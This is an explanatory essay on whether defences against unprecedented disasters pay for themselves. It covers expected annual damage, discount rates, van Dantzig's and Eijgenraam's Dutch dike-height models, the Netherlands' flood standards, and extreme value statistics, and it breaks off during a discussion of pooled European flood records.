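# Are defences against disasters worse than any on record worth their cost?

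## What does it mean for a defence to pay for itself?

Disaster defences, such as river walls, stronger buildings, warning systems and vaccine stockpiles, reduce the harm from floods, earthquakes, storms, epidemics and other damaging events. The cost is certain and comes early, but the benefit comes only when a disaster strikes and the defence prevents losses, which doesn't happen in most years. Economists compare the two with cost-benefit analysis, which converts both into their present value in money. The US Congress has required this analysis for federal flood works since 1936.

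A defence "pays for itself" when the losses it prevents, weighted by their probability, exceed its cost. Whoever paid for it need not get any money back. If a council spends $20 million on a flood wall, the gain goes to the households and businesses that stay dry, perhaps decades later.

When a river floods every few years, engineers can count the floods, so calculating whether a defence pays for itself is fairly routine. The calculation is harder for defences that would matter only in a disaster larger than any on record, because there are no past disasters of that size to count.

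### Risk and its parts

Disaster researchers divide risk into parts. The *hazard* is the damaging event, such as a river in flood. *Exposure* is the people and property in its way. *Vulnerability* is how easily they come to harm. A metre of water, for example, does more damage to some houses than to others. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a United Nations guide, includes human activity among the hazards, so the same terms cover an epidemic or an industrial accident. UNDRR's *Disaster risk*, which gives the UN disaster office's formal definition, adds capacity, meaning people's ability to cope. For floods, the National Research Council's *Methods for Assessing Flood Risk* (2015), part of a study of the US government's flood insurance programme, adds performance, meaning how well walls, reservoirs and similar works do their job.

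The division is useful because a community can act on any of the parts. It can wall off the river, stop people building beside it, or raise the houses already there.

We also need to know how likely a hazard is. The *annual exceedance probability* is the chance that an event of at least a given size occurs in a year, and its inverse is the *return period*, so a flood with a yearly chance of 1% is a "100-year flood". The name misleads people because such floods don't come at regular intervals. If the chance is 1% every year, a family that lives in the same place for 30 years has a 26% chance of at least one such flood, and a family that has just been flooded is no safer the year after.

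The *design level* of a defence is the largest event that its builders mean it to withstand. Dutch design levels were very high. Until the rules changed in 2017, according to TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, from a Dutch university textbook, the dikes of South Holland had to hold against water levels with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and many river dikes against levels with a chance of 1 in 1,250. Whatever risk remains once a defence stands is *residual risk*. Some of it comes from events above the design level, and some from defences that fail below it. Failure below the design level can be the bigger danger: TU Delft reports that Dutch river dikes designed for a 1-in-1,250 water level often have a yearly chance of failing of around 1 in 100, because the soil in or under a dike can give way before the water reaches the top. (A wall can also do some good in a flood that overtops it.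 The Scottish Government has a term for this, "above-design-standard benefits".)

### One yearly figure for every possible flood

A town may suffer small floods often and a huge one almost never. To account for both in a single figure, analysts calculate *expected annual damage*. They multiply the loss from each possible size of flood by the probability of a flood that size in a given year, then add the results.

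The National Research Council sets out the usual steps. Hydrologists use gauge records or models of rainfall and runoff to estimate how likely the river is to reach each height in a year. Engineers then work out how deep the water would be around the buildings, allowing for the chance that an embankment breaks. Damage surveys give the loss in dollars at each depth. The result is a curve of loss against the yearly probability of a loss at least that large, and the area under the curve is the expected annual damage. This estimate also depends on how buildings are valued. The flood insurance programme counted the full cost of replacing a building, while the Army Corps of Engineers deducted an amount for its age and condition.

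Suppose a town faces only two possible floods. One has a 1-in-100 chance each year and would do $100 million of damage. The other has a 1-in-1,000 chance and would do $1 billion. The smaller flood adds 0.01 × $100 million, or $1 million, to the town's expected annual damage. The larger adds 0.001 × $1 billion, also $1 million, so the total is $2 million a year.

The area under the curve is also $2 million a year. The chance of losing at least $100 million is 1.1%, since either flood would do it, which contributes $1.1 million. The chance of losing a further $900 million is 0.1%, which contributes $0.9 million. The $2 million is a long-run average. The town loses nothing for decades, and then it loses $100 million or $1 billion in a single year.

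Real rivers produce floods of every size, but an analyst often has damage estimates for only a handful of them. The result then depends a good deal on how the analyst fills in the damage between those estimates. *Estimation of expected annual damage*, from the Technical University of Denmark, reports that with few data points, two methods of measuring the area can give very different results. Suppose the town's two floods were points on a smooth curve, with every size in between also possible. A straight line between the points gives $4.95 million a year for that stretch of the curve. If damage instead rises in step with the logarithm of the return period, a shape that proved reliable in the Danish study even with few data, the figure is about $3.5 million.

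### The town builds a wall

The wall's cost comes now and its benefits are spread over centuries, so the town has to *discount* future sums, or reduce them to their present value. One reason is that people expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will mean less to them. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, written for the British government, Freeman and Groom (2026) divide a sum due in *t* years by (1 + *r*) to the power *t*, where *r* is the discount rate. At 3%, avoiding a $1 million loss next year is worth about $971,000 today. Avoiding the same loss in 30 years is worth $412,000, and in 100 years $52,000. Avoiding a $1 million loss every year for ever is worth $1 million ÷ 0.03 today, or about $33 million.

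A wall that stops the smaller flood costs $20 million. We assume that this includes maintenance, that the wall never fails in floods below its design level, and that it makes no difference in the larger flood. Its *net present value*, the present value of its benefits minus that of its costs, is $13.3 million. Its *benefit-cost ratio*, the present value of its benefits divided by that of its costs, is 1.67.

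Raising the wall far enough to stop the larger flood costs $40 million more. The extra height also prevents $1 million a year of expected damage, so it is worth about $33 million, less than it costs.

| | Cost | Present value of benefit | Net present value | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall against the smaller flood | $20m | $33.3m | +$13.3m | 1.67 |
| Raising it to stop the larger flood | $40m | $33.3m | −$6.7m | 0.83 |
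| Whole project | $60m | $66.7m | +$6.7m | 1.11 |

The town would have been better off stopping at the low wall, because the second stage lost half of the first stage's net gain. An official who sees only the bottom row would miss this loss, because the high wall's average ratio of 1.11 still passes the usual test. FEMA, the US disaster agency, treats a ratio of 1.0 or more as cost-effective in its *Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

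The *marginal return*, the benefit-cost ratio of the last increment of protection alone, shows whether that increment is worth its cost. The Scottish Government's *Flood protection appraisals* calls this the incremental benefit-cost ratio, which is the difference in benefits between two options divided by the difference in their costs. It recommends the measure for testing whether a higher standard of protection is worth the extra money.

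Picking the design with the highest ratio is also a mistake. If the extra height had cost $30 million instead of $40 million, it would have returned 1.11 times its cost. Building it would have lowered the whole project's ratio from 1.67 to 1.33 but raised the net gain from $13.3 million to $16.7 million. The town should keep adding height as long as the next increment returns more than it costs.

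Governments disagree about how much weight to give benefit-cost ratios. FEMA never waives its requirement that the projects it funds be cost-effective. In its *New Green Book*, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, warns officials against using the ratios as a crude pass/fail test.

### The discount rate

All of this used a rate of 3%, and governments do not agree on that either. Britain cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% in its autumn 2026 budget, as the University of York (2026) reported. The United States went the other way in April 2025, when the White House budget office withdrew a rate of 3.1% and restored the 7% it had first set in 1992. The same town, with the same river and the same wall, comes out like this:

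| Discount rate | $1m a year for ever is worth | Ratio, low wall | Ratio, extra height | Ratio, whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $66.7m | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2.22 |
| 3% | $33.3m | 1.67 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 3.5% | $28.6m | 1.43 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 7% | $14.3m | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The difference of half a percentage point in Britain's rate is enough to make the whole project pay for itself when it otherwise would not. At the American rate, even the low wall does not pay for itself.

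The 1.5% row is there because Freeman and Groom recommended that rate for what they call social insurance projects, subject to the Treasury's consent in each case. These are defences whose benefits arrive when the whole society is in severe decline, and pandemic preparedness is one of their examples. A pound is worth more to people who have just become much poorer, so benefits that arrive at such a time should be discounted at a lower rate. A defence against a flood in one town would hardly qualify, since the flood would leave the rest of the country largely unaffected.

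They also recommended that the standard rate fall to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75. For projects that run beyond 125 years, they wanted a fuller analysis of welfare instead of a standard rate. If the 2.25% rate continued forever after year 75, $1 million a year would be worth about $37 million, and the extra height would return $0.92 for every $1 spent, slightly too little to pay for itself.

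### Deaths

So far, the town's sums include only property. To include deaths, analysts use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation puts it at $14.2 million for 2025. This means roughly that if 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to have one fewer death among them. The figure does not measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person.

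Suppose the larger flood would also kill 15 people. That adds $213 million to the loss and about $7 million to the present value of preventing it, so the extra height now returns $1.01 for every dollar it costs. With 100 deaths, it returns $2.02. An analyst who leaves deaths out, perhaps because they find it distasteful to value them, can therefore reject a wall they would want. The Scottish Government asks appraisers to describe any significant effect they cannot value and to consider it in the decision.

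### The probability known least

Suppose we again count only property and use a rate of 3%, but the larger flood has a yearly chance of 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000. That flood now contributes $2 million a year to expected damage, and preventing it is worth about $67 million. The extra height returns 1.67 times its cost, the same ratio as the low wall, so the town should build it.

The town's own records will not help much in determining which of the two numbers is right. If the true chance of the flood in any year is 1 in 1,000, a century of records has a 90% chance of containing no such flood, and if it is 1 in 500, the chance is still 82%. The town should therefore expect a century without the flood either way. It can estimate the chance of the smaller flood more reliably, because a century should contain about one, and more modest floods provide some further evidence.

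The US flood insurance programme ran into the same difficulty. According to the National Research Council, the programme's analysts thought their curves would be unreliable if extended beyond the 500-year flood, so they assumed that every rarer flood would do as much damage as one twice as deep as the 500-year flood. Where the 500-year flood was 1.8 feet deep, for example, they treated all rarer floods as 3.6 feet deep. This assumption may be tolerable for setting premiums across a whole country, but it would be a poor basis for one town to decide whether to spend $40 million.

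There was little doubt that the low wall was worth its cost at 3%. The argument is about the extra height, whose value depends almost entirely on the probability the town knows least about. Statisticians have methods for estimating the chance of events that nobody has seen, and an analyst can also calculate how likely the flood would have to be for the extra height to break even.

A flood may be larger than any in one town's records even though similar floods have happened elsewhere, so other towns' records can help estimate its likelihood. If 100 similar towns on separate rivers each kept records for a century, they would have 10,000 years of records in total. Those records should include about ten such floods if the yearly chance in each town is 1 in 1,000, or about twenty if it is 1 in 500. That is enough to start telling the two probabilities apart, provided that the towns are alike and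 the same storms do not strike many of them at once.

Such pooling is impossible for a disaster larger than any in human history. A pandemic deadlier than any known, or a worldwide harvest failure, would affect everyone at once, and there is only one world's history to draw on. Even the fact that humans have never gone extinct is weak evidence of how likely extinction is, because no one would be alive to observe a history in which it had happened.

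## How high should a defence be when the hazard can be measured?

North Sea flooding is an easier case than a pandemic or a worldwide harvest failure, because people have measured the sea for a long time. Reliable high-tide readings at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, go back to 1888. Since the 1950s the Dutch have used them to calculate how high their sea dikes should be, even for floods much larger than any on record.

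Before 1953, engineers generally built a dike to hold the highest flood anyone had seen there. On 1 February of that year, the sea rose far above any earlier flood in Dutch history. It broke the dikes in 67 places, killed more than 1,800 people and caused 1.5 to 2 billion guilders of damage. The government appointed a group of engineers, the Delta Committee, to prevent a repeat. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, the mathematician David van Dantzig (1956) worked out how high the new dikes should be.

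### Van Dantzig's model

In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder had found that at Hook of Holland each extra centimetre of water level is rarer than the last by about the same percentage. This pattern is an exponential distribution. In TU Delft's notation, slightly simplified, the chance *P* that the sea rises above a height *h* in a given year is

*P* = e^(−(*h* − *A*)/*B*)

where *h*, *A* and *B* are all in metres. *A* fixes where the curve starts, since *P* is 1 when *h* equals *A*. *B* describes how quickly the chance falls with height: going up by *B* metres divides it by e, or about 2.72. In South Holland *B* is 0.33 m, so the chance halves with every 23 cm and falls tenfold with every 76 cm.

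Van Dantzig assumed that a dike of height *H* holds until the sea rises above *H*, and that the flood then destroys everything behind it. The expected annual damage is therefore *P* × *D*, where *P* is taken at the height of the dike and *D* is the value of everything destroyed. To get the present value of the damage from all future floods, he divided this by *r′*, the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. The calculation for the town in the previous section used the discount rate alone, because the town's losses stayed the same size. A growing region has more to lose every year, which partly cancels the discounting.

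Building has a fixed cost, *I*₀, plus a cost *I* for each metre added to the existing height, *H*₀. The total cost *C*, of the dike and of the floods that still get past it, is therefore

*C* = *I*₀ + *I* × (*H* − *H*₀) + *P* × *D* / *r′*

Every extra metre costs the same, but it saves less and less as the dike grows, because the floods it would stop become rarer. The total is lowest at the height where a little more dike costs exactly as much as it saves. At that height the derivative of *C* with respect to *H* is zero:

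*I* − *P* × *D* / (*B* × *r′*) = 0

Rearranging this gives the best yearly chance of flooding:

*P* = *I* × *B* × *r′* / *D*

The fixed cost and the existing height affect whether to start work at all, but not how high the finished defence should be.

For South Holland, the Delta Committee used *D* = 24.2 billion guilders, *r′* = 0.015, *I* = 40.1 million guilders per metre, *A* = 1.96 m and *B* = 0.33 m. The formula gives a chance of about 8 in a million a year, or 1 in 125,000. Solving the first equation for height gives *H* = *A* − *B* × ln *P* = 1.96 + 0.33 × 11.74 = 5.83 m.

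At 5.83 m the marginal return is exactly 1, but the return on the project as a whole is far higher. TU Delft puts the old dikes at 3.25 m, a height the sea would exceed about once in 50 years according to the formula. Raising them to 5.83 m would cost about 213 million guilders and prevent losses with a present value of about 32 billion, a benefit-cost ratio of around 150. About 95% of that benefit comes from the first metre, so the overall ratio can't tell us whether the last half-metre is worth building.

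### Which figures matter most

Several of these inputs were little better than guesses, as van Dantzig admitted in a section on "the doubtful constants". Changing them one at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Assumption | Best yearly chance of flooding | Best height |
|---|---|---|
| Committee's figures, unrounded | 1 in 122,000 | 5.82 m |
| *D* twice as large | 1 in 244,000 | 6.05 m |
| *r′* = 0.01 | 1 in 183,000 | 5.96 m |
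| *r′* = 0.03 | 1 in 61,000 | 5.60 m |
| *B* = 0.30 m | 1 in 134,000 | 5.50 m |
| *B* = 0.36 m | 1 in 112,000 | 6.14 m |

Doubling the damage halves the best chance of flooding but adds only 23 cm to the dike. The same goes for the money value of a life. Van Dantzig doubled the material losses in his own example, to cover deaths and the general disruption of a flood, and thought the implied sum per life was far more than anyone would accept as a general rule. Any sum that people would accept, he wrote, would have raised the dike by about a centimetre. (Deaths made more difference to the town's wall because the town had to accept or reject a large block of extra height that was close to breaking even.)

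The range for *r′* comes from van Dantzig's estimates of 3.5% to 4.5% for interest and 1.5% to 2.5% for growth. Varying *r′* across this range changes the height by 36 cm.

The two values of *B* come from different choices of which storms to count. When van Dantzig's colleagues counted only storms that had followed a particular band of latitude, the extra height that halves the chance rose from 21 cm to 25 cm. With *A* held fixed, that change raises the best height by 64 cm. Damage would have to be about seven times larger to have the same effect. So even for a hazard as well measured as this one, the answer depends most on the shape of the curve at heights where there are hardly any observations. Van Dantzig estimated a chance of 1 in 125,000 from less than 70 years of tides, and he conceded that nothing guaranteed the line would continue beyond them. The highest floods in his data were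 somewhat higher than the line predicted. If very high water does become rarer more slowly than the line implies, 5.83 m is too low.

He therefore looked for a height that would be safe even under unfavourable assumptions. Taking the worst reasonable value for every constant at once gave 6.73 m, but he considered this too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 m.

### Why the law allowed 1 in 10,000

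In 1958 Dutch politicians set a lower design level at Hook of Holland: 5.00 m, which the sea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching in any year. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006), a paper from the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, says that van Dantzig's calculation was one of the arguments behind the choice, but not the most important one.

Part of the explanation is that the Delta Committee supposed a dike would usually survive water somewhat above its design level, with some nuisance from water coming over the top but no break. It guessed that floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water reaching the design level. Land behind a dike built for a 1-in-10,000 level would then have a 1 in 125,000 chance of flooding, which matches the figure from the formula.

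If this guess was right, the lower dike was about as safe as it should have been. If a dike instead breaks as soon as the water passes its design level, adding the missing 83 cm for 33 million guilders would have prevented losses worth 148 million. Van Dantzig thought the legal level was clearly far too low and wrote in 1960 that he was greatly disappointed.

Standards elsewhere were based on even less analysis, according to *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* (Kind, 2014). For the rest of the coast, the committee adjusted the 1-in-10,000 standard according to how much damage a flood could do, but ignored the cost of the dikes. For the Rhine and the Meuse, a separate committee in 1993 considered only standards of 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,250. It ruled out anything stricter because earlier dike works had done so much environmental damage along the rivers.

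Dikes turned out to be less likely to survive high water than Dutch law had assumed. The law took every other kind of failure to be around ten times rarer than overtopping, but a national programme that modelled how dikes fail found the opposite along the rivers, hence the 1-in-100 chance of failure mentioned in the previous section. One important cause is piping, in which water under pressure seeps beneath the dike and washes out soil until it has opened channels and the dike above them collapses. OURCOAST, a European collection of coastal case studies, gives calculated chances that range from 1 in 2,500 in parts of the urban west to more than 1 in 100 in the rivers region. Kind estimated that floods in the country as a whole were two to five times more likely than the legal standards suggested.

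Extra height barely reduces the risk of flooding if a dike is much more likely to fail through weak soil than by overtopping. Suppose the soil has a 1 in 100 chance of giving way each year, and water has a 1 in 1,250 chance of coming over the top. The total chance of flooding is about 1.08% a year. Making overtopping ten times rarer lowers it only to about 1.01%. Van Dantzig's formula would still give a large return on the extra height, because it leaves out every cause of failure except overtopping.

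### When to raise a dike, and by how much

Eijgenraam had a different objection. He called van Dantzig's solution "both incomplete and wrong", because it mishandled economic growth.

Van Dantzig knew that the dikes were sinking relative to the sea, so he planned to raise them about every 75 years, by just enough to restore the original chance of flooding. But the land behind a dike also gets richer. With growth of 2% a year, a flood after 75 years would destroy about four and a half times as much, so holding the chance constant lets the expected annual damage keep growing. Repeating van Dantzig's calculation at that point would give a lower chance of flooding than the one he got.

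Van Dantzig's formula accounted for growth only through *r′*, so the first raising had to provide for all of it. As the growth rate approaches the interest rate, *r′* shrinks towards zero and the recommended height goes to infinity. The Dutch economy grew by roughly 3.8% a year over the next half-century, close to the 4% interest rate in his example.

Eijgenraam showed that the government should keep the expected annual damage, *P* × *D*, between two limits. This damage increases gradually as the sea rises and the region grows. When it reaches the upper limit, the government raises the dike enough to bring the expected damage down to the lower limit, then waits until it reaches the upper limit again. Raising the dike a few millimetres every year would be wasteful, because each project has fixed costs, such as drawing up plans and bringing in equipment.

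Planners can decide when to build by comparing building now with waiting another year. Waiting saves a year's interest on the cost of the work but exposes the region to another year of higher risk. Eijgenraam reran van Dantzig's pessimistic example on this basis. A typical later raising, of 1.29 m, costs about 116 million guilders, and a year's interest on that at 4% is 4.6 million. The work should start when the expected annual damage reaches about 4.8 million guilders, because raising the dike cuts it to less than 0.2 million, which saves as much in the first year as the interest.

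If the losses that a dike prevents keep growing, the dike can have a very large net present value and still be worth postponing. A positive net present value, the test in the previous section, is therefore not enough reason to build now.

On the same figures, the two methods give nearly the same first step. Van Dantzig's formula gives a raising of 2.44 m and Eijgenraam's gives 2.36 m. They part company afterwards:

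| | Van Dantzig | Eijgenraam |
|---|---|---|
| First raising, 1953 | 2.44 m | 2.36 m |
| Each later raising | 0.75 m | 1.29 m |
| Years between raisings | 75 | 73 |
| What stays within fixed limits | Chance of flooding | Expected annual damage |

Under Eijgenraam's schedule the right chance of flooding changes over time. In 1953 the highest acceptable chance was 1 in 4,150, and the chance just after raising the dikes would have been 1 in 120,000. By the next raising there would be much more to lose, so the highest acceptable chance would be about 1 in 18,000. Brekelmans, Eijgenraam and colleagues (2014), in *A mixed integer non-linear optimization approach to optimize dike heights*, found the same pattern with newer data. In their schedule for Central Holland, the region that includes Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, the chance of flooding just before each raising falls from 1 in 6,700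 to 1 in 22,000 and then 1 in 77,000.

All these schedules depend on forecasts of growth and sea level, and the forecasts will be wrong. Eijgenraam tested the effect of such an error for a low-lying area near Rotterdam. If the government expects the water to rise by 76 cm a century and it rises by only 22 cm, the first raising is 61 cm instead of 46 cm. The mistake adds €54 million, or 6%, to the total cost of dikes and floods. The extra height still makes the area safer and delays the next raising, even without a plan that adapts to new measurements. Eijgenraam thought that building too little would probably cost more than building too much, and recommended acting somewhat earlier than calculated.

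### Ten times safer everywhere?

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making the legal standards at least ten times stricter throughout the country. Part of its reasoning was the same as Eijgenraam's, that the population and the economy had grown a great deal since the 1960s and the standards had not kept up. The dike works would have cost an estimated €11.5 billion, but the committee did not compare costs with benefits.

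*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) found that stricter standards were worth their cost in only three regions. Tightening standards only there saved about €7.8 billion, and the Dutch government accepted the result in 2012 as a basis for legislation.

The three regions would receive two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements for about a third of the money. A euro spent in the rest of the country would therefore have bought roughly a quarter as much safety as a euro spent in those regions. The second committee's plan had the same flaw as the town's high wall, which had a respectable average return but included an increment that lost money.

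Kind's paper describes the analysis behind this. Researchers simulated more than 600 floods to see how far and how deep the water would spread. They counted deaths at about €7 million each, along with injuries and the distress of evacuation, and these human costs came to roughly 30% of total damage. Three of the results show why a uniform tightening made little sense:

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Damage ÷ cost | Best yearly chance of flooding |
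|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of Central Holland, near Rotterdam | €75.1bn | €348m | 216 | 1 in 13,700 |
| Betuwe, between the big rivers | €70.8bn | €850m | 83 | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen, a small area on the IJssel | €6.6bn | €35m | 189 | 1 in 8,700 |

Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose as the Betuwe but should be about three times safer, because its dikes are short and cheap to improve. In van Dantzig's formula, the optimal chance of flooding depends on the cost of protection divided by the damage a flood would do, so a small place can warrant more protection than a large one if its dikes are cheap enough to improve.

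Kind found that the standards along the Rhine and the Meuse were too low, while many on the coast were rather high. For most of Central Holland, the optimal chance of flooding was between 1 in 4,000 and 1 in 10,000, much higher than van Dantzig's 1 in 125,000. Van Dantzig had assumed that a flood would destroy everything behind the dike, but in the simulations floods from the sea were mostly shallower and less extensive than those from the rivers. Kind also used a higher discount rate, 5.5%.

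Kind put the 80% confidence range for these figures at a factor of five, so a best estimate of 1 in 2,000 had a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of the areas was much more reliable than the numbers, and the argument against a tenfold increase everywhere depended on the ranking.

People will pay extra to avoid a loss that would ruin them, so Kind added a premium to the material damage. The premium was only 8% because Kind assumed that the government would compensate households for 75% of their losses. If the government paid only 50%, the premium would rise to 41%. Dutch law does not oblige the government to pay any fixed share.

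### A floor under everyone's safety

Cost-benefit analysis can justify a high chance of flooding in a thinly populated area behind a long dike, because better protection would cost more than it saves. Eijgenraam (2007), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, accepted that people might still want a guaranteed minimum level of safety for everyone, but pointed out that the analysis cannot determine that level, which is a political decision.

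The Dutch flood standards that took effect in January 2017 limit the chance of a flood from any cause, whereas the old ones specified the water level that a dike must withstand. A dike with weak soil under it can therefore no longer meet its standard just by being tall. By 2050, everyone who lives behind the main dikes must have no more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. The Delta Programme, the national flood and water plan, calls this the base level of protection. The standard can be stricter where a flood could kill many people, do great economic damage or knock out vital infrastructure.

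To turn the floor into a standard for a dike, analysts have to estimate how deadly a flood would be, allowing for evacuation. If it would kill 1 in 100 residents, the yearly chance of a flood can be at most 1 in 1,000. If it would kill only 1 in 1,000, the yearly chance can be as high as 1 in 100, so better escape routes can justify a weaker dike.

Dutch law requires a review of flood-defence standards every twelve years. The first review's results appeared in January 2025 in Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025), a letter from the infrastructure minister to the Dutch senate. For most of the 215 dike sections that directly hold back floods, the reviewers saw no reason to change the standards. But the standards looked too strict for at least eight of the ten sections on the Wadden Islands, off the north coast, and for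 several in the Meuse valley, because new simulations showed fewer deaths there and the old assumptions about evacuation had been very cautious.

The letter also put the cost of bringing all the dikes up to standard by 2050 at €14 billion to €23 billion, when about €12 billion was available. A year later, in January 2026, Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de Minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026) reported that 230 of the 1,400 km of dike that need strengthening had reached the standard. The minister argued that needlessly strict standards in one place take money away from dikes that urgently need work elsewhere. The 2026 letter proposed relaxing the standard on the island of Schiermonnikoog from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and on two dike sections along the Waal, a branch of the Rhine, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3,000.

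On Schiermonnikoog the change would remove most of a planned dike project, and the islanders objected. According to the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2026), the two sides had agreed by June 2026 to draw up a safety plan for each island, starting with Schiermonnikoog, while the legal change went ahead. The plans should show by the end of 2026 what the other safety measures would cost compared with a stronger dike, in time for the minister to consider this before the new standards become law.

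## How can anyone estimate the chance of a disaster larger than any on record?

Van Dantzig got his chance of 1 in 125,000 by extending a curve far beyond his highest reading. But a town can work out something useful about larger floods from its records alone.

Suppose the town has *n* years of flood records. If the years are independent and conditions don't change, each of those years and the next *m* is equally likely to have the largest flood of all *n* + *m* years. The chance that the next *m* years will bring a flood larger than any on record is therefore *m*/(*n* + *m*). With 100 years of records, that chance is 30/130, or 23%, for the next 30 years and 1 in 101 for next year.

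The formula works for any hazard, whether large events become rarer quickly or slowly. *The Theory of Exceedances* (Rich, 1968), a report for NASA, applied it to the wind at Cape Kennedy, Florida, which could blow over a vehicle standing on the launch pad. The strongest wind in 17 years of records was 62 knots, and the chance that no wind in the next four years would exceed it was 17/21, or 81%.

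The formula gives the chance of a new record but not its size, because it uses only the ranking of the years. The size hardly matters for the vehicle if 62 knots is enough to topple it, but it matters a great deal for a dike. At the end of 1952, Hook of Holland had 65 years of readings, so the chance of a new record in 1953 was 1 in 66. That figure covers any new record, from one a centimetre above the last to the flood that broke the dikes in 67 places.

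A town cannot assume that the largest flood in a century of records is a 100-year flood. Its true return period has a 90% chance of lying between 34 and 1,950 years, a wide range for anyone deciding how high to build defences.

### Extending the curve

To estimate how far a flood might exceed the record, statisticians fit a curve to the largest floods they have and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics behind this, shows which curves to use. Choose a high threshold *u* and look only at the amounts by which events exceed it. For nearly all the distributions that people use in practice, those amounts approach a *generalised Pareto distribution* as the threshold rises. Among events above *u*, the share that exceed it by more than *y* is then

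(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

Here *σ* sets the scale, in metres for a flood, and *ξ* is the shape parameter, which controls how quickly very large events become rarer. When *ξ* is zero, the curve is van Dantzig's exponential. When *ξ* is positive, the distribution has a fat tail: far enough out it behaves like a power law, in which each doubling of size divides the chance by about the same factor. When *ξ* is negative, there is a largest possible event, and nothing can exceed the threshold by more than *σ* divided by the size of *ξ*. (This is one of several methods in Smith and Weissman's *Extreme Values*, a draft textbook. Others use each year's largest event.)

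South Holland shows how much the choice of curve matters. On van Dantzig's curve, the sea has a 1 in 10 chance of exceeding 2.72 m in a year and a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding 3.48 m. Now draw a power law through the same two points. The level rises by a factor of 1.28 each time the chance falls tenfold, so the exponent is ln 10 ÷ ln 1.28, or about 9.3, and

*P* = 0.01 × (*h* / 3.48)^(−9.3)

| Yearly chance | Level on the exponential curve | Level on the power law |
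|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.72 m | 2.72 m |
| 1 in 100 | 3.48 m | 3.48 m |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.24 m | 4.45 m |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.00 m | 5.70 m |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.76 m | 7.29 m |

The sea would rise above a 5.83 m dike once in 125,000 years according to the exponential curve, but about once in 12,000 years according to the power law. The curves are only 21 cm apart at the 1-in-1,000 level, and a century of readings will probably not include a sea level that high.

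This power law has a *ξ* of about 0.11. The standard error of an estimate of *ξ* is roughly (1 + *ξ*) divided by the square root of the number of events above the threshold. If the sea passes the threshold once a year on average, a century of readings includes about 100 events, and the standard error is about 0.1. A century is therefore too short to reliably distinguish 0.11 from zero, or zero from −0.1. If *ξ* were −0.1 above the 2.72 m level, with the scale still at 0.33 m, the sea could never rise above 6.02 m. Cutting the standard error to 0.025 would take about 1,600 years of readings.

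Statisticians can include more events by lowering the threshold, but most of the extra ones will be ordinary, and ordinary floods can have different causes from the worst ones. Partly for this reason, *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments* (Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues, 2023) calls extrapolation "notoriously inaccurate".

The choice of curve also changes what height is worth building. With the Delta Committee's costs, the best dike height is 5.83 m on the exponential curve and 6.84 m on the power law. Mistakenly building to 5.83 m when the power law is right loses about 60 million guilders at present value, while mistakenly building to 6.84 m when the exponential is right loses about 28 million. So a government choosing between these two heights should pick the higher one if it thinks the power law has more than about a one in three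 chance of being right.

Even on the power law, very high seas become rare fairly quickly. Losses often have much fatter tails. For tornadoes in the United States from 1970 to 2011, Jo and Ko (2018), in *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster*, fitted power laws to the damage. Their exponents imply that ten times as much damage to property and crops is only about three times rarer, and that ten times as many deaths and injuries is about ten times rarer. Using six years of data from an American electricity company, Ahmad and Dobson (2024), in *Quantifying Distribution System Resilience from Utility Data*, found that a power cut costing customers ten times as much was about six times rarer. They had 3,706 events to work with, but only about 37 of those cost more than $3.3 million, and they warned that it was uncertain how far anyone could extend the curve beyond the costliest.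 (If the tail really is this fat all the way out, the average loss is infinite, a problem for a later section.)

Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, calls the part of a distribution beyond the largest observation the "invisible tail". It can hold much of the risk. If a town's yearly losses followed a power law with an exponent of 1.2, about 46% of its expected annual damage would come from years worse than the 1-in-100 level, so a century of accurate records could leave out nearly half of its expected losses.

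### Finding more evidence

The obvious way to improve the estimate is to extend the record further back in time. Large tsunamis leave sheets of sand far inland. Minoura and colleagues used these layers in *The 869 Jogan tsunami deposit and recurrence interval of large-scale tsunami* (2001) to estimate that a very large tsunami struck Japan's Sendai plain every 800 to 1,100 years. The last had struck in 869, so another seemed due, and one struck in 2011.

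This was far better evidence than a century of tide readings. But three layers in about 3,000 years is a small sample, and by the usual 95% standard it is consistent with anything from one such tsunami every 340 years to one every 4,800. The sand also shows only the minimum distance the water travelled. River floods leave traces too, but Bertola and colleagues note that these often don't provide what flood managers need.

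Pooling records from similar places can supply large events without going back so far. Bertola and colleagues collected the largest flood of each year at 8,023 river gauges across Europe, with an average of 51 years of data per gauge. They identified 510 floods since 2000 that were far outside local experience. For each one, they looked for rivers in the same broad climate region with a similar catchment area, average flood and year-to-year variation in floods. They then drew an upper line, or envelope, from the largest floods on those rivers, using only data from before the flood they were trying to anticipate.

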